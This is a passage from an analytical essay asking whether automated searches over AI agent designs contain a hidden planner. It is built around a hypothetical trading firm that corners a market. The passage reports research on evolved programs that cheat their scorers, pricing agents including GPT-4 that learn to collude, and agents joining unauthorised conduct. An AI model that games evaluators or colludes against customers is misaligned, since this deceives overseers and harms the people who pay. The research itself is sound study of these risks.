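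The calculation doesn't show that every evaluator is this simple, since one that outputs only four bits might contain far more information than that. It also treats all compositions as equally likely at the start, whereas a language model trained on text about corners might propose one early. The 32 bits are enough only to pick entries from the menus, so the language models that run the firm have to supply the knowledge to buy stock or negotiate a contract.

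The generator may also receive much more than the verdict, such as the error logs in HyEvo. Suppose the trading firm's log records whether each of the twelve suppliers was free to sell to rivals in each month of the year. Its 144 yes-or-no entries can convey up to 144 bits, 36 times as much as the verdict. A generator that reads this log could detect that the free suppliers disappear in spring and work out the rest of the corner from a single run, so the minimum of eight rounds would no longer apply. The evaluator could stay as simple as before, because the extra information would go from the trial to the generator.

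### Moving knowledge from the test to the generator

Bennett and Dietterich's mid-1980s paper *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* explains how knowledge can move between the parts of a search. In the simplest generate-and-test procedure, the generator contains only the knowledge needed to produce candidates, and virtually all the other knowledge is in the test. Test incorporation means moving some of the test's knowledge into the generator, so that it stops producing candidates that are bound to fail. To solve x + 3 = 10, for example, a simple generator might produce one whole number after another. Rearranging the equation gives a generator that produces only 7, so no test is needed.

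Tests differ in what they contain, although the idea that the test starts out with almost all the knowledge seems to support the hidden-planner view. In Bennett and Dietterich's example of someone opening a safe by trying every combination, the safe is the test, and its lock contains the winning combination. An equation whose solution is 7 implies that number without containing it, so anyone with the equation can predict which number will pass.

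A rule for comparing bank balances does not specify or imply which combination of agents will win, because that also depends on how suppliers and rivals behave. Bennett and Dietterich do not analyze interaction with an outside environment, so in their examples one of the components must contain the knowledge of what works. A search that tests combinations in a market can get that knowledge from the market instead. An evaluator that compares balances does not have to represent power as a means to a higher balance.

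Bennett and Dietterich also describe incorporation during a search, as when a memory of failed candidates stops the generator from proposing them again. An archive of trading firms does something similar on a larger scale. Once the search has found a firm that corners a market, a generator that builds on the best firms in the archive may keep producing such firms, even if nothing in the evaluator or the generator identifies cornering. An auditor who read only the evaluator would miss this, because the useful information would be in the archive.

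Bennett and Dietterich hoped to show that test incorporation could produce every general-purpose search method, but hill climbing was a counterexample. Hill climbing makes one small change to a candidate at a time and keeps the changes that raise the score. It is sure to reach the best candidate only if the scores form a single peak with no flat stretches. Whether they do depends on both the generator, which determines what counts as a small change, and the test, which determines the score, so it can't be determined from either one alone. The route to the corner probably has flat stretches, since changing one policy may gain nothing until the other two are in place. A search could fail to find the corner even though its evaluator would score the corner highest.

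### What an observer cannot yet predict

A further argument for the selection view comes from open-ended search. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in terms of an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The products are novel if, for any t and any later T, there is an even later T′ with

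E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E is the average over chance variation. In other words, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict from what the observer knows now. The products are learnable if seeing more of them always helps, so that

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T

A television that shows random noise is learnable, but it soon stops being novel because the observer learns the overall pattern of the noise. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels stays novel, but it isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human players because people could learn from its play, but it kept beating them in new ways.

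This example shows that a criterion can lead to a strategy without describing it. The rules that decide who wins at Go don't describe any good moves, yet training on wins and losses produced moves that experts would almost never have chosen. But AlphaGo, like AlphaGo Zero, also planned its moves.

Novelty also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs both new and learnable, a mouse can't learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. A search could surprise its owners with a strategy that its evaluator had predicted and even described. The owners' surprise therefore doesn't show whether the evaluator makes predictions, represents the strategy, or represents power as a means.

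Some evaluators for open-ended search would need to contain a lot of knowledge. Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models to select candidates as well as to vary them, because these models have learned from human data what people find interesting. Such an evaluator would model what interests its human observers, but it might model very little of how the chemical market works.

The search over trading firms could be open-ended only for a limited time, because its menus permit a finite number of compositions. Hughes and colleagues allow for such limits. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, showed little that was new after about a month of training.

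### Three kinds of evaluator

Which of the four meanings applies depends on whether the evaluator judges a plan by reading it, simulating it, or measuring what happens when someone carries it out.

| | Model that judges plans by reading them | Simulator with a score | Measurement of real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the criterion | Yes, usually in its instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts which actions meet it | Yes, if its verdicts are reliable | Yes, as far as the simulation is accurate | No |
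| Represents the winning strategy | Yes, if it understands why the plan works | Its steps, while the candidate runs | No |
| Represents power as a means | Possibly | Not necessarily | No |

The hidden-planner view is most convincing for a model that judges plans by reading them. The plans aren't carried out during the evaluation, so the model has to predict their consequences from its own knowledge. To prefer the corner for the right reason, it must infer that the contracts cut off the rivals' supplies while the full warehouse protects the firm. It then represents the strategy, at least while it evaluates the plan, though it might do so only in terms of shortages and prices, without any general concept of power.

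A judge can also choose the corner for a bad reason, such as an impressive style of writing. It then doesn't need to understand the strategy, but its verdicts are a poor guide to which firms would make money. Reliable judging restricts the search to strategies whose value the judge can recognise. These can still be novel, since a judge may see the merit of a plan it would never have come up with. But the judge is likely to reject a strategy that works for reasons it doesn't understand.

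A simulator can reward a good strategy without containing a description of it. Its author might write one rule that suppliers with exclusive contracts refuse other buyers, and another that rivals raise their prices when they run short. Together these rules make it profitable to corner the market, even though neither describes that strategy and the author may never have thought of it. The simulator records the winning firm's contracts and stock as it runs, so an auditor could watch the firm corner the market, though nothing in the record would label the strategy.

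In such a simulator, the rules that predict outcomes are separate from the rule that defines the criterion, and neither has to represent the whole strategy. The evaluation can be divided further, as in El and Zou's experiments, where each simulated person reacted only to the messages and no part of the evaluator had to predict how the majority would vote. By contrast, SocioHack's builders wrote rules into the simulator that made the planted loopholes advantageous.

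A learned simulator may contain much more than separate rules. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model built to simulate agents' environments by predicting what happens next. If a search used such a model to simulate the chemical market, an auditor couldn't assume that the model contained no information about cornering a market, since its training data very probably covered the subject. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also explores combining the agent and the world model. The evaluator's predictions and the candidate's plans could then come from the same model, and an auditor would have trouble separating them.

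The selection view is strongest when the evaluator measures real results, because this requires the least knowledge. But it is also by far the slowest and most expensive way to score a candidate. The minimum of eight rounds would take eight years, even with sixteen real firms trading at once, and those firms would affect one another's results if they shared a market. Trying 10,000 random compositions would take 10,000 firm-years. Builders therefore have good reason to use a simulator or a judge, either of which gives an auditor more to examine than a closing balance does. With real firms, one of them would also have to corner the market before the search could record how well that strategy worked.

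## Is the language model that writes the candidates doing the planning?

Even if the evaluator only checks a bank balance, the generator could be planning. If a language model trained on a lot of text about contracts, pricing and monopolies writes a composition because it predicts that the composition will corner the market, then the generator did the planning, and the bank balance is only evidence that the plan worked.

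### What "blind" means

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell published a theory that people reach new ideas by producing variations without knowing which will work and keeping the ones that do. He called this blind variation and selective retention. According to Cziko (1995), in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, Campbell thought such a process needs a mechanism that introduces variation, a consistent process of selection, and a mechanism that preserves or reproduces the selected variations. In a search over agents, these are the generator, the evaluator and the archive.

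Campbell never defined "blind" exactly. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell gave examples and a few criteria, never required the variations to be random, and later tried to replace the word with "unjustified". Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes three meanings that people often confuse. The table applies these meanings to two possible generators for the trading firm.

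| Meaning of "blind" | What it requires | Random draws from the menus | Language model that knows the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every candidate is equally likely | Yes | No |
| Undirected | Candidates don't become more likely because they would score well | Yes | No |
| Unjustified | The generator doesn't know in advance whether a candidate will score well | Yes | Often |

When biologists call mutation blind, or undirected, they mean that no mutation becomes more common because it would help the organism, though some mutations are much more common than others. Kronfeldner argues that scientists' hypotheses aren't blind in this sense, because useful ideas are more likely to occur to people who are looking for something useful. For the same reason, the output of a language model instructed to maximise cash isn't blind. But training on a relevant subject doesn't by itself make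 a model's proposals directed. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, although the model that altered the agents' instructions had presumably been trained on plenty of economics, it had no information about what the market paid for, so the payment rule couldn't influence what it wrote.

Campbell accepted that most hypotheses are far from random, and explained this by arguing that useful shortcuts store the results of earlier trial and error. In Cziko's example, a blind man looking for the way out of an unfamiliar house can search faster and more safely with a cane than with his hands, but he still doesn't know where the door is. A language model is a shortcut of this kind, since its training text records what generations of merchants tried and how it turned out. Campbell thought that such knowledge narrows a search, but that "wise or stupid, restraints on the search space do not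 explain novel solutions".

Campbell's theory fits the selection view, but we can't use it to decide whether the generator plans, because Campbell also counted thinking as trial and error in the head. Someone who wants to fit a piano into a living room imagines several arrangements of the furniture and rejects most of them before moving anything. On this account, a model that planned the corner would also be using variation and selection, with imagined firms instead of simulated ones. Whether the generator plans depends on how much it can foresee.

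Simonton offers a way to grade foresight. Let g be the probability that an idea comes to mind straight away, u its usefulness, and v how much its creator knows about that usefulness beforehand, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

creativity = (1 − g) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness = g × u × v

and an idea is blind to the extent that v is close to zero. If g and v are both 0.5 and the idea turns out to be fully useful, creativity and sightedness both equal 0.25. The same idea can therefore be partly guided and partly blind.

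For the trading firm, v may well be high for each part of the corner but low for the whole. A model trained on text about commodity trading can predict that buying before the busy season is often profitable. It is less likely to predict that, with these twelve suppliers and these rivals, combining early buying, exclusive contracts and price matching will leave the rivals with almost nothing to sell. SocioHack comes closest to measuring v. Its model found many loopholes but could barely predict which of two plans would score higher.

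### How the generator limits the search

An evaluator can only choose among the candidates that the generator writes. If a strategy appears in a fraction p of candidates, and the candidates are independent of one another, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a language model has a 0.001 chance of writing a particular strategy on each independent try, the chance that it writes the strategy at least once in 1,000 tries is about 63 percent. Raising that to 95 percent takes about 3,000 tries. If the model has zero chance of writing the strategy, more tries won't help, even if the evaluator would have scored the strategy highly.

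When the generator draws policies at random, p for the corner is 1/16³, or 1 in 4,096. A language model could make p much higher or lower without planning a corner. Suppose it picks early buying, exclusive contracts and price matching a quarter of the time each, because each looks sensible for its role. Then p rises to 1/4³, or 1 in 64, and 191 tries give a 95 percent chance of at least one corner. If safety training instead leads the model to pick exclusive contracts only once in 1,000 compositions, and it chooses the other policies at random, p falls to 1 in 256,000. Even 10,000 tries then have less than a 4 percent chance of producing a corner.

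Test incorporation likewise saves a lot of testing but makes the generator leave out any candidate whose merit it fails to recognise.

The formula treats p as fixed, but a search that builds on earlier candidates can raise it. Suppose each new firm is a copy of an old one, except that the generator picks one role at random and redraws its policy at random. If the old firm has none of the three policies that the corner requires, one change can't complete it, so p is zero. If the old firm has two of them, the generator must pick the right role out of eight and the right policy out of sixteen, so p is 1 in 128. That is 32 times the chance for a composition drawn from scratch. The search benefits only if it keeps the firm with two of the policies as a stepping stone.

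### Does building on earlier designs help?

Comparing an evolving search with plain sampling shows how much stepping stones help. In plain sampling, the generator writes every candidate from scratch and the evaluator picks the best at the end, so there is still selection, but no candidate builds on an earlier result.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. They ran three versions of Meta Agent Search. In the standard version, the meta agent reads all the earlier designs before it writes a new one. In the second, it saw only the seven human-made designs that seeded the archive, and in the third, it saw the seven highest-scoring designs so far. They then took the design with the best training score from each version and tested it on new questions. The table gives average test scores over three runs.

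| Questions | Best seed design | Sees all designs | Sees only the seeds | Sees the best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Reading the whole archive gave worse average scores than ignoring everything the search had produced. El and colleagues conclude that working from the best seven is better than either, but it scored only slightly higher than ignoring the archive on the training questions (60.3 against 60.0) and slightly lower on the new questions. Scores varied by several points from run to run, so these results don't show a difference between those two approaches. The meta agent could get the whole average gain over the seeds without learning anything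 from its own earlier attempts.

They also checked how varied the designs were by comparing which training questions each one answered correctly. The designs tended to succeed on the same questions, especially when the meta agent worked from the best seven. The designs it wrote from the seeds alone covered the most questions between them. This comparison makes good designs look more alike than bad ones, because designs with more correct answers tend to overlap more, but a second measure showed similar trends. Building on winners may therefore raise p for strategies that resemble the current winners and lower it for the rest.

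Automated design also has an upfront cost. If designing an agent costs D, running it costs c per question and it answers a fraction a of questions correctly, then the cost per correct answer over n questions is

(D + nc) / (na)

As n grows, this approaches c/a, so a design can pay for itself only if its c/a is lower than that of the best seed. The designs generally cost more to run than the seeds. El and colleagues found that the version of automated design that was given only the seeds broke even after about 15,000 questions in reading comprehension and general knowledge. In the other cases, automated design never broke even. The result could be very different for the trading firm, where a single strategy that gave control of a market might cover the cost of the whole search.

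### Counting tokens instead of candidates

Comparisons of evolutionary search with plain sampling usually give both methods the same number of candidates. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, object that this gives the two methods very different amounts of computing. In their runs, each candidate in an evolutionary search used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes the program being revised and part of the archive. An independent sample, which needs only the task description, used 4,000 to 6,000.

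Oved and colleagues tested three evolutionary methods on five programming tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the generator. They ran each method 40 times on each task, with 200 rounds per run, and compared the results with a pool of 8,000 independently generated programs per task. With equal numbers of tokens, the best evolved score was at most 5 percent above the best sampled score in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and method, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. Evolution led by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. They explain that on this problem, editing a good program keeps producing better ones over many steps.

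They emphasize the switch from matching candidates to matching tokens, but their figures suggest that checking the winning programs mattered more. After they removed programs that cheated, evolution led sampling by at most 6 percent outside the Heilbronn problem, even when the two were matched only on number of candidates. Matching tokens lowered the average ratio of evolved to sampled scores only from 1.09 to 1.07. The largest apparent lead came from a program for scheduling 300 database transactions. It scored five times as high as the best sampled program, but it had scheduled only three of the 300. In the worst run on that task, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same trick, because selection had spread it through the archive.

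The comparison may also understate what evolution can do. The last doubling of the number of independent samples improved the best score by 0 to 3.6 percent, depending on the task, while evolved scores were still rising when the token budget ran out. This would happen if independent sampling had nearly exhausted what the model writes from the task description alone, while evolution was still changing what the model was likely to write. SocioHack's comparison of evolution with plain sampling also had mixed results.

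### A written record of strategies

Most evolving searches store only programs and scores, so two programs that use the same idea in different code look like separate discoveries. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a written record of strategies. Before writing a program, the model diagnoses the parent program's weaknesses and describes a strategy for the next one. The search groups the archive by the meaning of these descriptions, then shows the model one strategy from the parent's group and one from another group, with their scores but without their code. Every ten rounds, a language model uses the descriptions and scores to report which kinds of strategy are working, which have stopped improving and which remain underexplored. *SEAEVO* doesn't change the evaluator or the rule for choosing parents.

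Luo and colleagues added SeaEvo to two existing searches, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, and report an average gain of 20.6 percent over four tasks in computer systems. The gain was 32.1 percent for ShinkaEvolve and about 9 percent for OpenEvolve. The larger gain depends heavily on one run. On Prism, a task about running language models efficiently on servers, three runs of ShinkaEvolve with SeaEvo averaged 43.6, compared with 26.3 without it. One of the three scored 78.0, and the other two averaged 26.4. If the best run had also scored 26.4, ShinkaEvolve's gain over the four tasks would have been about 16 percent.

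Even the score of 78.0 needs checking. Oved and colleagues found that the scorers for two of the four tasks, Prism and transaction scheduling, accept programs that skip most of the work. Someone would have to rerun the Prism winner to find out whether it contains a better strategy or a way around the scorer.

A test on packing circles into a square suggests which parts of SeaEvo matter. The search averaged 2.502 without any of them. Having the model state a strategy before each program made almost no difference (2.504), while the regular survey on its own raised the average to 2.563. Using all the parts together raised it to 2.630, but each run cost about a third more. Each average comes from only three runs, and results for most of the partial versions varied widely between runs.

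So keeping a record of strategies probably helps. More of the benefit seems to come from comparing many ideas and moving away from those that have stopped improving than from naming an idea before acting on it. A search can make progress without such a record, as both base searches did. Luo and colleagues note that a model with too little knowledge of a field may misjudge strategies and abandon useful ones early. In that case, the record would lower p.

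A generator that uses the survey is closer to planning, since it predicts which direction will produce good results and chooses accordingly. But it plans the next step of the search, and it may still fail to predict what a particular candidate will do. In the trading firm's archive, the description "secure supply early and protect margins" could fit thousands of compositions, including a few that corner the market.

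### Does the model plan the parts or the whole?

These results could mean that the language model plans parts of a strategy and selection finds which combinations work. The model can explain why a firm might want exclusive contracts or a full warehouse, and the search finds what the two do together. The results could also mean that the model can already produce the whole strategy, either from its training or by reasoning, and selection only picks it out from the other candidates.

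The second reading fits most of the tasks in these comparisons, where sampling did about as well as evolving, while the first fits the Heilbronn problem. However, the comparisons measured scores, and two programs with nearly equal scores can work in completely different ways. For example, a firm that cornered the market might end the year with only a little more cash than one that simply traded well.

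Finding the corner in a plain sample isn't enough either, because random draws also produce it occasionally. Better evidence would be that the three policies occur together more often than the model's rate of picking each one predicts. If the model picks each policy a quarter of the time, independently of the others, all three should appear together in 1 composition in 64, so a rate of 1 in 10 would show that the model is linking them.

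An experiment could test this by running four versions of the search on the trading firm, each with the same total budget. The researcher would identify market corners by the share of suppliers under exclusive contract and the rise in prices, and would leave both figures out of the score.

| Version | What writes the candidates | What each candidate builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Language model | Nothing |
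| Evolving search | Language model | Firms with the most cash |
| Random survival | Language model | Earlier firms chosen at random, with shuffled scores |
| Random generator | Random changes to policies | Firms with the most cash |

If the language model plans the whole strategy, plain sampling should often produce corners, and the three policies should appear together more often than chance predicts. If it plans only the parts, the three policies should appear together in plain sampling about as often as chance predicts. The combination should become common only in the evolving search, in firms descended from ones that had two of the three. The version with random survival would show whether rereading its own work is enough to make the model drift towards corners. If the random generator also finds the corner, the search doesn't need a generator that plans.

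The plain sample would have to be large. A thousand compositions without a corner would rule out only values of p above about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

The model might also work out the corner partway through, after reading about firms that had reached it by chance, much as EURISKO turned patterns in its simulated battles into rules. To detect this, the researcher could ask the model to predict each firm's cash before the test. If corners appeared in the archive before the model predicted that the three policies would do especially well together, then selection found the strategy and the model learned it afterwards. If the prediction came first, that would suggest the model had planned the strategy.

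The model's training text very probably describes market corners, so the experiment would need repeating in a market with invented rules, where an unfamiliar combination of policies wins. The model couldn't recall a strategy for a market nobody had written about, although it might still deduce one from the rules.

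## Can selection work when no component holds the objective?

In most of the searches described so far, some component uses the result of each trial to choose which candidates to build on. A market doesn't need such a component, because firms that keep losing money close and other firms copy whatever seems to be working. If such a process can also find strategies that raise profits or control prices, an auditor may have no central evaluator to inspect.

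### Survival in place of a score

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets favour profitable behaviour whether or not any firm maximises profit. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Alchian doubted that firms could even use maximum profit as a guide, because each action can lead to many outcomes and the ranges for different actions overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of ruin, a firm can't choose between them just by aiming to maximise profit.

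Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look wise even though they were lucky. If the petrol stations move to another road, the travellers stranded there can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

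An industry can likewise adjust to higher wages even if no firm does. Suppose wages rise and no manager changes how many people the firm employs in response. Firms that already used less labour now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm uses less labour than before.

Someone or something still has to detect the losses. Creditors stop lending to a firm that can't pay, and in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, a program removed agents that went bankrupt. But each check covers only whether one firm can pay its debts. No component has to compare all the firms or define success for the whole market.

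Alchian started with firms that choose at random to show how much survival alone could explain, but he didn't claim that real firms act this way. He then added firms that copy successful rivals and try things out. In his account, imitation, innovation and positive profits correspond to heredity, mutation and natural selection in biology. Imitation can also produce innovation, when a firm copies a rival badly and the mistake is profitable.

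In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter give a fuller account of what firms inherit and copy. They describe a firm's behaviour as a set of routines, its regular ways of setting prices, ordering stock, hiring and so on. Much of a routine exists only in the habits of the people who carry it out, so possibly no one in the firm can describe all of it. Firms keep their routines while profits are acceptable. When profits fall too low, they look for improvements close to what they already do, or they imitate others. Profitable firms also expand, which makes their routines more common even if no other firm copies them.

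### Slow selection, bad copies and moving targets

A routine that is slightly more profitable than the rest can take a very long time to spread. Suppose firms with a new routine start with 1 percent of an industry's capacity and grow by 5 percent a year, while all the others grow by 2 percent. They would need almost 160 years to reach half the industry. If they grew by 20 percent a year instead, they would need about 28 years. Selection is even weaker where competition is mild, because a firm can survive with many poor routines as long as it makes some profit.

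Long survival is also poor evidence that a firm does anything well. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by chance alone.

Winter had earlier criticised Alchian's argument for not explaining how successful behaviour persists and spreads. A firm that made money by accident may act differently the next year, and a rival may not know which of its practices to copy. This objection is much weaker for AI agents, because an owner can copy their instructions and code exactly. Agents can also imitate one another. In a July 2026 incident, AI agents joined in unauthorised conduct after seeing their peers do so. But an exact copy of the trading firm from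 the earlier example would not get the same results in the same market, because the suppliers would already have exclusive contracts with the first firm, so the strategy could spread only to other markets.

Alchian himself noted that a firm learning by trial and error needs to compare each result with the last, which it can't do if conditions have changed in between. Even in a stable world, it may get stuck at a local optimum. He concluded that an individual firm can't count on converging on the best strategy in a changing environment. Successful strategies emerge across the economy as a whole, because many firms try different things, most of which fail.

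Selection can still work under some kinds of change. *Evolving Strategies for Competitive Multi-Agent Search* (Bahçeci, Katila and Miikkulainen, 2023) simulated competing innovators whose discoveries raised or lowered the value of similar ideas, as growing demand or a crowded market would. The evolved strategies did better than hand-designed ones, partly by following areas whose value was rising. They could do this because the changes followed a pattern. However, the experiment selected strategies by an explicit score, so it doesn't show that a market would select them as well.

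### Rewarding difference

A search can also have an evaluator that ignores the objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that scoring progress towards an ambitious goal often leads to a dead end, because the intermediate steps may not resemble the goal. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. If a two-legged robot is supposed to walk, a score for progress might reward falling as far forwards as possible. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, and once the search has tried the different ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

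The usual measure of the novelty of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours among the current candidates and an archive of past ones, and dist is a measure of how different two behaviours are. A candidate scores highly if even its nearest neighbours are far away.

The best-known test used a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, and the other, called novelty search, rewarded them for finishing somewhere new. Lehman and Stanley report in *Abandoning Objectives* that novelty search solved the harder of two mazes in 39 of 40 runs, while the search for the exit solved it in 3. They later found that novelty search also had an advantage across a wide variety of randomly generated mazes.

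The evaluator in the maze needs a description of behaviour, a measure of distance and a record of what has already happened, but not the route or even the location of the exit. Here the description was the robot's final position, which is very useful because a robot that keeps reaching new positions inside a closed maze must eventually reach the exit. When the researchers opened the outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search lost its advantage. The experiment also needed a test for reaching the exit, because someone has to recognise a solution when it appears.

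For the trading firm, the result would depend heavily on which behaviour the evaluator recorded. If it recorded only the closing balance, novelty search would look for unusual balances, including unusually large debts. If it recorded how many suppliers remained free to serve rivals, the search would eventually try firms that left none. Whoever chose that measure would have steered the search towards control over supply without making it a goal.

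Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like, has no overall goal. Users build on one another's published pictures, and they have produced recognisable cars, faces and butterflies. According to Lehman and Stanley, the immediate ancestors of these pictures usually looked nothing like them, and users who set out to make a particular kind of object often failed. When researchers set the finished pictures as fixed targets, the same algorithm couldn't evolve them again effectively. Picbreeder does still have many evaluators, because each user has tastes and can recognise a car.

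### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

The best evidence that a harmful result can arise when no component aims for it comes from pricing experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing programs compete, each rewarded only for its own profit. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

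They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program has a table that estimates the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. After each period it updates one entry by the rule

Q_new = (1 − α) Q_old + α (π + δ max Q_next)

where π is the profit it has just made, max Q_next is the best estimate for the situation it has reached, α is the weight on new information and δ is the weight on future profit. There were 15 possible prices, and each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 situations with 15 choices in each, or 3,375 entries. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate.

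Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, πᴺ is the profit when each firm does its best in a single round of competition, and πᴹ is the profit when both charge what a monopolist would. Zero means full competition, and 1 means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each, the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent.

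The programs might have charged high prices because they failed to learn how to compete. Economists call high prices collusion only when firms sustain them by punishing anyone who undercuts. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested what happened when punishment couldn't work. As they reduced the weight on future profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent, of which up to 12 points could come from the spacing of the permitted prices. Programs with no memory, which can't punish, also made only modest gains. Programs that had memory and gave enough weight to future profit learned to punish a price cut for a limited time and then return gradually to high prices. At one typical setting, both programs found a best response to the other in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect responses was 0.2 percent.

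The strongest objection is that the programs learned slowly. At the middle of the range of settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That would take more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Calvano and colleagues note that prices started to rise much earlier, and that they chose a slow method on purpose. Still, a firm might abandon the program long before it learned to collude, and competitors could take advantage of it in the meantime. Collusion also weakened with more competitors, but it remained substantial with three or four.

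Each program does have an objective, its own profit, and is a minimal kind of planner, because it compares the predicted value of 15 prices before choosing one. But neither program's table contains the two firms' joint profit, and neither was built to keep prices high. The experiment therefore shows that two learners can reach a collective result that neither represents as a goal. It doesn't show that selection among firms would produce that result, because it has no population of firms from which a market selects survivors.

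### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods, because they start with a good deal of knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 into almost the same market. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each received the prices, its own sales and its own profits for the last 100 periods, and could write down plans and insights to use in later periods. Neither was told to collude, or that its competitor was a computer.

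The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first set repeated this priority and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and included a note that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but the first set led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

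The effect persisted when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the profit-focused instructions. They also added a sentence to GPT-4's undercutting instructions giving earlier profits priority over later ones, which should make collusion less attractive. The table shows averages for the last 50 periods, and its last column shows profit gain using Calvano and colleagues' measure.

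| Seller | Price | Profit per firm | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0% |
| GPT-4, undercutting instructions | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
| GPT-4, same with early profits preferred | 1.69 | 28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profit-focused instructions | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 | 100% |

GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 did with the undercutting instructions but earned less on average. A few poor runs probably pulled down its mean, since its median profit was 29.19, a gain of 60 percent.

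Fish and colleagues also paired a profit-focused agent with an undercutting agent, seven times at each of the three currency scales. Both agents still charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent earned more than its opponent. If only the higher-earning firm in each pair survived, the undercutter would remain. If owners instead copied the instructions used in the most profitable markets, they would spread the profit-focused version, because two profit-focused agents do very well together. Survival within a market and copying between markets can therefore favor different instructions, though the experiment included neither process.

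Other work suggests that agents can coordinate on more than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing markets of AI agents, describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with memory came to specialise in different products without communicating directly. It also reports a finding by Affonso (2026) that online platforms and sellers can independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. This resembles the trading firm's corner, because each party supplies one part of a strategy that harms someone else. Agents that can send messages may simply agree to coordinate. Fish and colleagues cite an Andon Labs experiment in which language models used other channels of communication to collude, and in that case some component did represent the arrangement.

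*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, argues that such collusion doesn't require a misaligned agent, since each agent successfully pursues the goal it was given. This fits the pricing results if alignment means serving the firm's owner, but less well if an aligned agent should also care about the customers who pay the higher price.

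### Do the agents intend to collude?

The GPT-4 agents wrote down their plans, so Fish and colleagues could look for the reasons behind the prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. Of those, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the profit-focused instructions.

A model's stated reasons may have nothing to do with what it does, so the researchers tested whether the plans affected prices. They reset their simulations to early periods, erased the agent's notes and replaced its plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. The plans seem to influence prices, but these changes are small compared with a monopolist's markup of 0.92, and erasing the notes may account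 for part of them.

The pattern of prices gives some further support. In runs with the profit-focused instructions, an agent's price tended to be 0.10 higher for each 1.00 increase in its competitor's price in the previous period, after allowing for the agent's own previous price. With the undercutting instructions, the figure was 0.02. Fish and colleagues interpret this as reward and punishment. The pattern would also fit a simpler habit of following the competitor's price, like the pricing policy in the trading firm.

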